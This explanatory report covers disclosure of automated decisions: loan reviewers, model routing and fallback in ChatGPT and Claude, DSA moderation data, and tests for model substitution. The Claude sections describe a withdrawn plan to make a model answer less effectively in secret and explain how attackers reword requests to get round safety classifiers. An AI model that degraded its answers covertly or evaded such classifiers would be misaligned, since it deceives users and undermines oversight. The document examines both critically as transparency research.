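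A reviewer may have authority on paper without knowing it. The Australian tax officer could legally have waived all of Pintarich's interest, but he believed that anything above $75,000 needed a senior colleague's approval. A reviewer who believes he can't overturn a result will behave like one who can't. An auditor should therefore ask reviewers what they think they are allowed to do, and check what happened to those who used that authority. An auditor can also underestimate people without formal authority, since a junior employee with no power to approve a loan may still change the outcome by persuading a manager to look again.

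The time spent on a file can rule out a review more reliably than it can prove one. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a few seconds are enough for some cases, such as a loan application that lacks a required signature. A long time shows only that the file was open. An auditor can estimate how long a competent person needs for the simplest file and treat anything shorter as a warning sign.

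The fourth kind of evidence, overrides that coincide with the machine's errors, is the strongest. Suppose three reviewers each get the same 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides one in 20 at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Reads the files | 50 | 40 | 10 |

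The second and third reviewers have the same override rate of 5%, so a lender that reported only this rate would make them look equally careful. A better measure is

h − f

where h is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer overrides and f is the share of right ones. It is 0 for the first reviewer and about 0 for the second. For the third it is 80% minus 1%, or 79 percentage points. A company that set its staff a quota of overrides would push them toward the second row.

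If all 1,000 proposals were right and the reviewer read every file and agreed every time, the record would show no overrides, just like the record of someone who signs everything. Some legal tests would treat this reviewer unfairly. According to Mike, the legal scholar Sarra would call a decision solely automated unless the company can show that a person intervened in a way that would have altered the outcome. A reviewer who rightly agrees could never meet a strict reading of that standard. A fairer test is whether the reviewer would have changed the result if the proposal had been wrong.

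A lender can test whether a reviewer catches errors by slipping in files with known errors, and stopping any that involve real applicants before they take effect. If the reviewer misses all of 20 planted errors, the lender has good reason to worry, because someone who catches even one error in seven would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time. However, reviewers may learn to recognise planted files, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as they are in the logs of AI agents. The test also works better for errors that everyone will agree are wrong, such as an outdated income record, than for bad judgments about risk. Those are hard to plant because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

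An overseer checking a single past case usually has only the file. It helps if the file includes the reviewer's reasons, especially if the reviewer gives them for agreeing as well as for overriding, as the consultancy The DPO Centre recommends. "Agree with proposal" would fit any refusal, but someone can check a reason like "Income of 2,600 confirmed against the September payslip", and the loan reviewer couldn't have written that truthfully without noticing that his figure was 19 months old.

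## Telling users which model answered

The lender's record can show that reviewer 118 confirmed a refusal. Someone who uses a chatbot usually sees only a product name, and several models may answer under it. A message to such a product can pass through these parts:

1. A classifier, usually a smaller model, checks the message for subjects that the company restricts, such as writing malware.
2. A router picks a model, for instance a fast one for an easy question and a slow "reasoning" model for a hard one.
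3. That model writes an answer, and classifiers may go on checking while it does.
4. If a classifier blocks the request, the program may send it to a second model as a fallback.

The classifier may also read the main model's internal activity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe in Claude Opus 5 does this on every request and sends whatever it flags to a further check.

Some systems switch models when a user reaches a usage limit, regardless of what the user wrote. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an OpenAI help page describing a limit of 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. After that, a "mini" model answered, but the label on the screen stayed the same.

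### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users thought it was a single model. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) explained that in ChatGPT the name covered a router and several models, including gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking and a smaller "mini" version of each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu of models a "very confusing mess", and the router was supposed to choose a model for users.

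OpenAI disclosed the variants in a technical document, but users couldn't easily tell which one had written a particular answer. This affected how they should read the company's test results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) gave scores for models at high "reasoning effort", which it described as the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. Those scores didn't apply to answers from gpt-5-main-mini.

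Users complained about getting worse answers, losing control and losing GPT-4o, an older model some of them were attached to. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the router. It brought GPT-4o back for some paying users and let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The technology news site The Decoder also noticed that hovering over the Regenerate button now showed which model had written the answer. This disclosed the component behind an individual answer, though probably only people who already suspected a switch would look there.

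Even then, naming one model may not have been enough. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman he believed the router sometimes sent parts of a question to different models and combined the results, though he couldn't confirm it.

### Sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a user shows signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

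The switching began later that month, with no notice on the screen. The Decoder reported that users had found a model called gpt-5-chat-safety answering some of their messages. One of them, who goes by Lex, tested the system and found that emotional or personal messages often went to this model even when they were harmless. A second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to handle requests for something possibly illegal. These findings came from users probing the product, but OpenAI's explanation fits most of them.

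Paying subscribers were angry. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, noted that they couldn't turn the switching off and quoted one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained the system in a post that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said that the switch applied to sensitive and emotional topics, that it lasted one message at a time, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

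Telling users which model answered only when they ask is a weak form of disclosure, because they have to suspect a switch before they think to ask. The router also handles the question separately as a new message, so a truthful answer may name the model that is answering now rather than the one that wrote the disputed reply. Lex found that questions about the model's persona or awareness triggered a switch, so asking which model was answering might sometimes have caused one.

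OpenAI could reasonably have worried about interrupting someone in distress with a notice about which model had answered. A small label next to the reply would have avoided most of that problem.

The company dropped the router for most users a few months later. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to 11 December 2025. Users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model themselves, and OpenAI said it wanted to give them more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, gives two other reasons. A source said that the router had reduced daily use, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had also made ChatGPT more expensive to run by increasing the use of reasoning models, which according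 to Altman had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. For everyone else, the change also ended the special handling of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. These users could now be fairly sure which model had answered them, although transparency doesn't seem to have been the main motive.

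### Codex and GPT-6

The same problem soon came up in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. On 12 February 2026 a subscriber noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logs, which listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Ask HN* (2026), the subscriber's post on a forum for programmers.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers were looking for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sending risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity. A test version of the command-line program already showed a message when this happened, and OpenAI promised to add the message to all its programs within days. OpenAI therefore started rerouting traffic before all its programs could tell users about it. The log had been correct from the start, but few people read logs while they work.

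OpenAI now does this differently for companies that use its models through the API, the interface through which other software sends requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that a flagged request can return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The customer then gets no answer, so they can't mistake another model's answer for one from the model they requested. A general name for OpenAI's cybersecurity models is a less reliable guide to which model answered, because the model behind it can change and depends on the customer's access.

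In ChatGPT, one name still covers several models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 introduce "GPT-6", which means GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for people on the free and Go plans. Anyone who picks the "Pro" reasoning setting gets GPT-6 Astra. Two colleagues could both truthfully say they had asked GPT-6 even though they had used different models, and they could find out why from the release notes.

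### Claude Fable 5's two kinds of safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 went only to a few vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), requests in its apps that classifiers flagged for cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw which model had answered.

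The first version of that 319-page document also described a different kind of safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage, since removed, in which Anthropic said this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". There would be no fallback, and Fable 5 would answer less effectively.

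Anthropic named three ways a safeguard could make Claude Fable 5 less effective. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by adjusting or adding a small number of weights. In each case Fable 5 would still write the answer, so the label "Claude Fable 5" would be correct even though the safeguard had changed the outcome. In a second passage, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully", which is hard to reconcile with making it less effective on purpose.

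Reporters had trouble keeping the distinction clear. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, although Anthropic had expressly ruled that out.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their own traffic affected. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic and nearly all the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of what they sent. If they sent 1% of all traffic, it would have affected about 3%.

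### The objections and the reversal

Critics objected within hours, for different reasons. Goldman (2026) collected several responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, thought that "secret sabotage" would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

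Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, so telling users which model answered would not resolve his complaint. He argued that Anthropic would advance the frontier and concentrate power by continuing to use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that its only serious mistake was hiding it.

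Anthropic had separate reasons for the restriction and the secrecy. It feared speeding up other developers whose models might be just as risky and have weaker safeguards, and its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. It also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their AI chips.

The reasons for secrecy were more practical. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand people probing it. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly, with "very few false positives" (harmless requests caught by mistake).

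In the same statement, Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It had announced the reversal by 10 June, a day after the launch. It would now visibly send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal. The revised system card followed on 11 June. A day later, new US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so the visible safeguard was hardly used before then.

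### What Claude users see now

When a request falls back to another model in one of Anthropic's apps, the app notifies the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The app then stays on that model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. The next table draws on Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

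| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Restricted biology | Restricted work on frontier AI | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | Blocked |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 answers | No fallback | No fallback | Blocked |

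Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged message then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit it or choose to send it to a less capable model. This goes further than a label, because the user learns about the switch before it happens and can prevent it.

People who see the notice may still not understand what caused the switch. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's message was harmless.

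### Reading the API's disclosure

Many people use Claude through another company's product and never see these notices. Suppose the lender's staff assistant sends questions to Claude through the API and shows the answers on the lender's own screen. The employees learn about a switch only if the lender's program passes the information on.

By default, the API makes no second attempt. A blocked request comes back with the value "refusal" in a field called stop_reason, usually along with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A developer who wants an answer anyway can turn on fallback, and can either let Anthropic choose the second model or name up to three models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which a classifier stops Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers. These are the parts of the response that show what happened:

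| Part of the response | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| model | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that produced the returned message |
| fallback block: from | claude-fable-5 | The model that declined |
| fallback block: to | claude-opus-4-8 | The model that took over |
| fallback block: trigger | refusal, category "cyber" | Why the first model declined |
| usage.iterations, first entry | message, claude-fable-5, 535 tokens in, 0 out | The first attempt, which produced no text |
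| usage.iterations, second entry | fallback_message, claude-opus-4-8, 412 tokens in, 264 out | The second attempt, which produced the answer |

The top-level model field is enough for a simple label showing which model answered. The fallback block also shows that a hand-off occurred and gives a reason for it. The usage list is a short decision record of every attempt. Anthropic bills each attempt at the rate of the model that ran, so customers have a financial reason to check the list.

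A program has to read these parts together. If every model on the list declines, the last refusal also appears as a fallback_message, so that entry alone doesn't prove that anyone got an answer. If a classifier stops Fable 5 halfway through a streamed answer, which appears on the screen as the model writes it, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text, and the fallback block marks where the switch happens. But the opening message has already listed Fable 5 as the model, so a program that reads only that message will credit Fable 5 with the whole answer.

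Later turns are easier to get wrong. After a fallback, the API stores which model took over for about an hour and may send the next messages in that conversation straight to that model. Fable 5 doesn't run on those turns, so it can't decline, and the response contains no fallback block. The developer can still recognise such a turn from the model field and from a usage list that has a fallback_message but no entry for Fable 5. However, the response doesn't include the reason for the switch, so an auditor would have to look for it in the earlier turn.

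Even the earlier turn may not help, because some refusals fit none of the named categories. Their category is null, which Anthropic says is a permanent value, not a placeholder. The trigger also has no entry for the passage that set off the classifier. If one of the lender's stored documents described an old cyberattack, the response could show a "cyber" refusal but not which document caused it.

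API customers who let Anthropic choose the second model can't be sure which model it will be until the answer arrives. The choice depends on the original model and the category of refusal, and Anthropic doesn't include this routing in the API's list of models. The help pages for the apps do list the second models currently in use. A hospital or bank that has approved particular models for a task would do better to name the second model itself.

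### Visible or hidden

People who know which model answered can judge the answer better. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Without a record of these fallbacks, a researcher would publish a "Fable 5" score that partly measured Opus 4.8. Nobody could reliably reproduce that score either, because a change to the safeguard's classifiers could alter it even if the model stayed the same. The gap between the models may be small for a single question, and some of the gap here may be due to chance.

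The 0.03% understates how much hidden safeguards damage trust in answers. When Fable 5 gave a poor answer about training infrastructure, a researcher couldn't have told whether the model was weak at the subject, the question was unclear or the safeguard was on. Researchers would have had the same doubt about answers the safeguard never affected. A degraded answer can also do more harm than a refusal, because a user who is refused can go elsewhere at once, while one who trusts a subtly worse design for a training run may spend weeks and a great deal of computing power on it. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, which users would have had trouble telling from ordinary ones.

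The main argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps attackers probe the safeguard. An attacker who sees a notice after every blocked request can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Hiding the category wouldn't help much, because the attacker mainly needs to know whether the safeguard was triggered. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain. Even then, outside tests can sometimes show that a model isn't behaving as it should.

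Visible safeguards may therefore have to be broader, so that users can't get past them with small changes of wording. Anthropic calls the extra breadth a safety margin. For cybersecurity, it gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would block many harmless requests. In late June it trained another classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. The new classifier stopped that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When Anthropic made the frontier AI safeguard visible, it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives from that safeguard too.

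Later evidence suggests that much of this drawback was temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that safeguards would intervene on 85% fewer medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. By then Anthropic also counted frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. So within about three months, a visible safeguard had become fairly precise on the subject for which the company had thought it needed a hidden one. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they don't show how many of the requests it wanted to stop got through.

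Companies can also discourage probing without hiding anything. Anthropic now charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those for biology and frontier AI, and says it does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. OpenAI can suspend an API customer whose traffic looks suspicious too often. Both measures can hurt innocent customers, but those customers at least know that something has happened and can complain.

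User complaints help a company find its mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report harmless requests that its classifiers have blocked, and uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. With the hidden safeguard, a researcher working on AI for cancer who got a weakened answer would not have known there was anything to report. Anthropic would have had to rely on its own checks for its estimate of "very few false positives", without reports from the people best placed to notice an error.

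## Public reports of automated and human moderation decisions

Anthropic and OpenAI chose how much to tell users about a switch between models, but social media companies in the EU have less choice. Whenever they remove or restrict a user's post, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, requires them to tell the user whether software had a part in the decision and to file that information in a public database. This makes the DSA the largest trial so far of disclosing which component acted. The companies also publish summary reports on their moderation, and researchers have found that these often don't match the database.

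### Detection and decision

Under the DSA, the notice to the user is called a statement of reasons. Article 17(3)(c), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires it to cover "the use made of automated means in taking the decision" and whether automated means found the content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that online platforms, such as social networks, marketplaces and app stores, must send every statement to the Commission without personal data. The Commission opened its database for these statements in September 2023.

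The database has a separate field for each half of that clause. The automated detection field can be "yes" or "no", and the automated decision field can be "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated". If a model flags a post and a moderator removes it, the entry should be "yes" and "not automated". If a user reports a post and a model removes it, the entry should be "no" and "fully automated".

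In the first case, a single label such as "human decision" would not show that the model selected what a person saw, as the router did in the loan case.

The database covers only restrictions, so a platform files nothing when a moderator reviews a flagged post and leaves it up. Readers therefore can't use it to find out how often moderators overrule the software. The database also leaves out the post itself, so they can't judge whether the case needed human review.

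On 2 September 2026, the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43% of them as fully automated decisions. That figure is a poor measure of automation on social media, because one large company can file most of the statements. In the database's first 100 days, Google Shopping filed 67.8% of them.

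### The first 100 days

In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025) analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms filed between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024. The table shows each platform's most common combination of the two fields.

| Platform | Automated detection | Automated decision | Share of the platform's statements |
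|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes | Fully | 92% |
| Facebook | Yes | Partially | 99% |
| Instagram | Yes | Partially | 93% |
| LinkedIn | Yes | Not | 64% |
| YouTube | Yes | Not | 51% |
| Pinterest | No | Partially | 98% |
| Snapchat | No | Not | 74% |
| X | No | Not | 100% |

Some of this variety is probably real, since a network for professionals has different problems from a video app. But Trujillo and colleagues also compared the statements with the transparency reports that the DSA also requires from platforms, and found three large contradictions.

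TikTok stated in its report that 45% of its removals, excluding adverts, were automated, but the share in the database was 95%. The report covered only September 2023, so the two periods barely overlapped, but TikTok is unlikely to have doubled its use of automation within weeks.

X marked no statement as automated in either field. But in its report for 28 August to 20 October 2023, X attributed 36.5% of 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of 2 million actions on accounts to automated means. X also filed only 466,400 statements in 100 days, though it reported about 2.05 million actions in 54 days. According to the statements, X's moderators found and acted on every item the day it was posted, without help from software. Nearly all of these items were synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, which are hard to recognise by hand in large numbers.

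Meta described automatic removal as its normal practice. For 25 April to 30 September 2023, it reported 46.68 million automatic removals on Facebook (93.94% of the total) and 75.11 million on Instagram (98.44%). Yet none of the statements it filed listed a decision as fully automated. Its reports and statements are consistent only if "partially automated" and "fully automated" mean the same thing.

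TikTok's statements showed more automation than its report, while Meta's and X's statements showed less than their reports. An overseer therefore can't correct the errors in the database by assuming that every platform understates its use of software.

A single decision may produce many statements. On 5 October 2023 YouTube restricted 732,400 items, compared with a daily median of 112,800. Almost all were adverts, which YouTube said it had disabled without automation. Trujillo and colleagues find this implausible. An employee may have made a decision about an advertiser, after which software disabled all of its adverts. "Not automated" would then describe the decision correctly, but nobody would have looked at most of the adverts.

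### Automation and speed

A database with dates and automation fields can also show whether software acts faster than people. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) studied 439 million statements from the same eight platforms, all from the first four months. Automated detection was associated with faster enforcement, and manual review with longer delays. When TikTok applied a decision only in France, for example, it relied more on manual detection, and the median delay was more than 30 days. Some of YouTube's median delays exceeded 100 days. The comparison of delays excludes X because its data were unreliable.

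The 30-day delay runs from the date of the content to the date of the decision, so it includes any time before somebody noticed the post as well as the time a moderator took to decide. Manual cases more often begin with an outside complaint, which may arrive weeks after the post. They may also be harder, since platforms tend to use software for clear violations and leave unclear ones to people. A platform that automated its manual cases might therefore gain much less speed than the correlation suggests, and make more mistakes.

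### After the reports became standard

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. In the last 100 days, X still marked 99% of its statements as purely manual, with no delay between post and decision. The difference from the first 100 days was not statistically significant. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its lack of transparency, so an open investigation wasn't enough to change these entries.

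The Commission then introduced standard templates for the transparency reports from 1 July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first standard reports with 630.27 million database statements from the second half of 2025. The next table covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their own rules, which make up most of their moderation. The reports and the database should show the same number of these actions. The last column counts partially automated decisions as fully automated, which favours the platforms.

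| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report | Gap in the automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | Small |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | Larger than Facebook's |
| YouTube (adverts) | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | Very large |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | Very large |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | Small |
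| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | Very large |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | Small |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | Very large |
| X | None | 20.87 million | No comparison possible |

Reporting had improved since 2023, when the researchers had to copy figures out of each report by hand. The common format let them make these comparisons with a program. TikTok's share of automated decisions was now fairly consistent between the two sources. Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising business each gave two totals within about 10% of each other.

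The old contradictions remained, however. X marked nearly all its statements as manual, and Meta still filed no fully automated decisions. The report listed about 180 times as many actions on YouTube user content as the database did. Adverts made up more than 94% of YouTube's statements, so an automated share calculated from the database would mostly reflect how YouTube handles advertising.

YouTube's adverts also show that matching totals don't guarantee matching labels. The counts differed by less than 2%, but the gap in the automated share was 1.5 on the Cohen's h scale, which runs from 0 for equal shares to about 3.14. Shares of 50% and 99.9% would give that gap. YouTube, Pinterest and LinkedIn all described their moderation as much more automated in their reports than in their statements.

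Pinterest had the largest gap, although its report had been among the most consistent in the first audit. It filed 99% of its statements as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision, but reported very high levels of purely automated action. Counting "partially automated" as "fully automated" doesn't remove the gap, presumably because detection is still listed as manual.

There were similar gaps for actions prompted by outside notices, even though the platform should know when somebody else found the content. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements for notices of illegal content from users and organisations, but reported only 2,961 such actions. It may have classified ordinary user complaints differently in its statements and its report. That can't fully explain the mismatch, because Snapchat filed only 2.45 million statements of all kinds but reported 19.79 million own-initiative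 actions.

The new reports must also state how well the automated systems perform. Facebook gave an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52. Recall is the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches. Because most posts break no rule, a system can be right about almost every post and still miss half of the violations. YouTube gave a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for adverts. It seems likely that YouTube measured something different from the others, because the first figure, taken literally, means its software catches only about one in 670 violations by users.

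### Why the figures disagree

The clearest cause is an ambiguous definition. In the Commission's guidance, "fully automated" means that "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention", but Trujillo and colleagues found no definition of the decision process. It could start when a model examines a post, or much earlier, when people train and test the model. Meta has reviewers who check its models' accuracy on current content, and it may count their work as human involvement. On that reading, almost no decision would be fully automated, because people build and test every model.

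"Partially automated" is even broader, since it could describe a moderator who carefully reads a post flagged by a model or one who approves a model's proposal in two seconds. Courts and data protection authorities treat these cases very differently when deciding whether a person made the decision, but the database records both under the same value.

A second cause is that different teams probably prepare the two sets of figures. In the 2026 follow-up, Trujillo and colleagues scored the quality of each platform's data from 1 to 5. X got 1.00 for its statements, the lowest score, and 4.67 for its report, tied with Facebook and Instagram for the highest. It would be odd for a single team to do such different work on the same actions.

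The evidence from Instagram is more direct. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the number of closed accounts in Instagram's reports with the number in the database. The third report gave 18.0 million, while the database gave 12.6 million for the same period. The fourth report gave 18.5 million and the database 23.7 million. Because the gap changed direction, consistently filing too few statements can't explain it. In its risk assessment, Instagram acknowledged that it generates some of the data for its statements from logs after the event, not directly in the moderation process. Its outside auditor, Ernst & Young, found that it had no fully standard process for reconciling the two sources.

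Incentives also matter, though their effect is harder to prove. None of the eight platforms gave the language of the content in the first 100 days, although most can probably detect it automatically. Trujillo and colleagues presume that the platforms left the field blank because it was optional. Reporting automation accurately takes engineering work, and a platform gains little from it unless somebody checks. Papaevangelou and Votta discuss the risk of "performative compliance", in which platforms use the database mainly to show that they are complying.

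Tessa and colleagues say that platforms may have left out details by accident, or on purpose to keep their moderation somewhat opaque. Deliberate concealment only weakly explains X's automation fields, since X published high shares of automation in its own report. It more plausibly explains missing statements, because without them outsiders have only a total and no individual cases to examine.

### Better definitions and checks

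A better definition of automation could resolve much of the disagreement over Meta. Trujillo and colleagues propose asking only whether a person dealt with the particular post, account or group. Detection would be fully automated if nobody flagged it, and the decision would be fully automated if nobody reviewed it. Testing the model on other posts wouldn't count as human involvement. The researchers would also give the detection field the same three values as the decision field.

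The proposal would still produce some odd labels. Platforms often find terrorist or copyrighted material by comparing uploads with a list of known files. If a moderator judges one video and software then removes 1,000 copies, the proposal would label all 1,000 removals fully automated because nobody looked at those copies, even though the moderator's judgment determined each removal. A field linking each copy to the original decision would let an investigator find the moderator responsible if that judgment was wrong.

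Clear rules on scope would help with other gaps. The Commission could specify when platforms should report adverts separately, and whether a complaint made through an app's ordinary report button counts as a legal notice. It could also separate actions on accounts from actions on posts. The first version of the database had no option for accounts, so Facebook and Instagram filed more than half of their statements under "other".

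No definition of "partially automated" can explain how X could have found and judged hundreds of thousands of synthetic items by hand on the day they appeared, or why the database lacks more than 99% of YouTube's reported actions on user content. Those cases need checks, the simplest of which are automatic. For example, the database could have rejected on arrival about 12,000 statements that TikTok filed on 10 May 2024, in which moderation preceded publication. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend validating the transparency reports automatically before they are published. The Commission could also compare the totals every six months and ask for an explanation when they differ by more than, say, 10%.

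Researchers have to make these comparisons fairly soon, because under the Commission's retention policy the daily files leave the public download page after 18 months. The files used in the audit of the first 100 days should therefore be gone from the page, and anyone repeating the audit would need an existing copy.

Somebody also has to act on the results. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Users can also put pressure on platforms, but they usually see only their own statements of reasons. *Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint about Facebook's moderation decisions by the German civil rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, argued that these statements must contain enough detail for users to pursue their legal remedies. A user who reads that a decision was "partially automated" can't tell whether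 to complain about a faulty model or a careless moderator.

Even if the database and the reports agree perfectly, both could be wrong, because both come from the same company. If a moderator approves 500 removals with one click and the software logs 500 human decisions, the totals in the database and the reports will still match. Finding that error requires access to the company's internal records, including what the moderator had on screen and for how long.

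## Checking from outside that a disclosure is true

Most disclosures, like the platforms' moderation reports, come from the company that controls the system. An outsider checking one needs evidence that the company can't simply write for itself. Researchers have studied such checks most for language models, partly because providers have switched models without telling users.

### One model promised, another served

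Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set out the problem formally. A provider advertises and bills for one model but may run another. The other model could be smaller, retrained, or quantized, which means that it stores its weights in fewer bits to save money. For any prompt x, each model has some probability of producing each reply y. The auditor has to choose between two hypotheses:

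H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

P_spec is the distribution of replies from the advertised model, and P_actual is the distribution from whatever model is running. A good test rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a substitution and needs few requests. Most tests also need replies that are certain to have come from the advertised model. If the model can be downloaded, the auditor can run a copy to get them. For a closed model, they are available only from the company's own service, so an auditor can check a reseller of Claude against Anthropic's service but has no independent source for checking Anthropic itself.

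The obvious checks, asking a model what it is and rerunning its prompt on a trusted copy, don't work. When Cai and colleagues asked models what they were, the replies gave the model family or developer, but gave reliable information about size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A rerun can't be relied on to produce an identical reply, because small rounding differences between computers build up. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling off, produced 80 different outputs.

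### Comparing many replies

A better test is to ask a trivial question many times. A model that has to pick a letter at random tends to prefer some letters, and different models have different preferences. Suppose an auditor asks for A, B or C 100 times on the official service and 100 times on a reseller's, with these invented results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official service | 60 | 30 | 10 |
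| Reseller | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Expected from each if both run the same model | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

The expected counts are the averages of the two rows above. The auditor then adds up the following over all six observed counts:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 10.8

Two identical services would give 10.8 or more in only about one test in 220, so an auditor who accepts false alarms in 5% of tests would flag the reseller.

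In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five such questions 50 times each and combine the results. They tested all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. For the four advertised models whose costs they analysed, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and its 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents.

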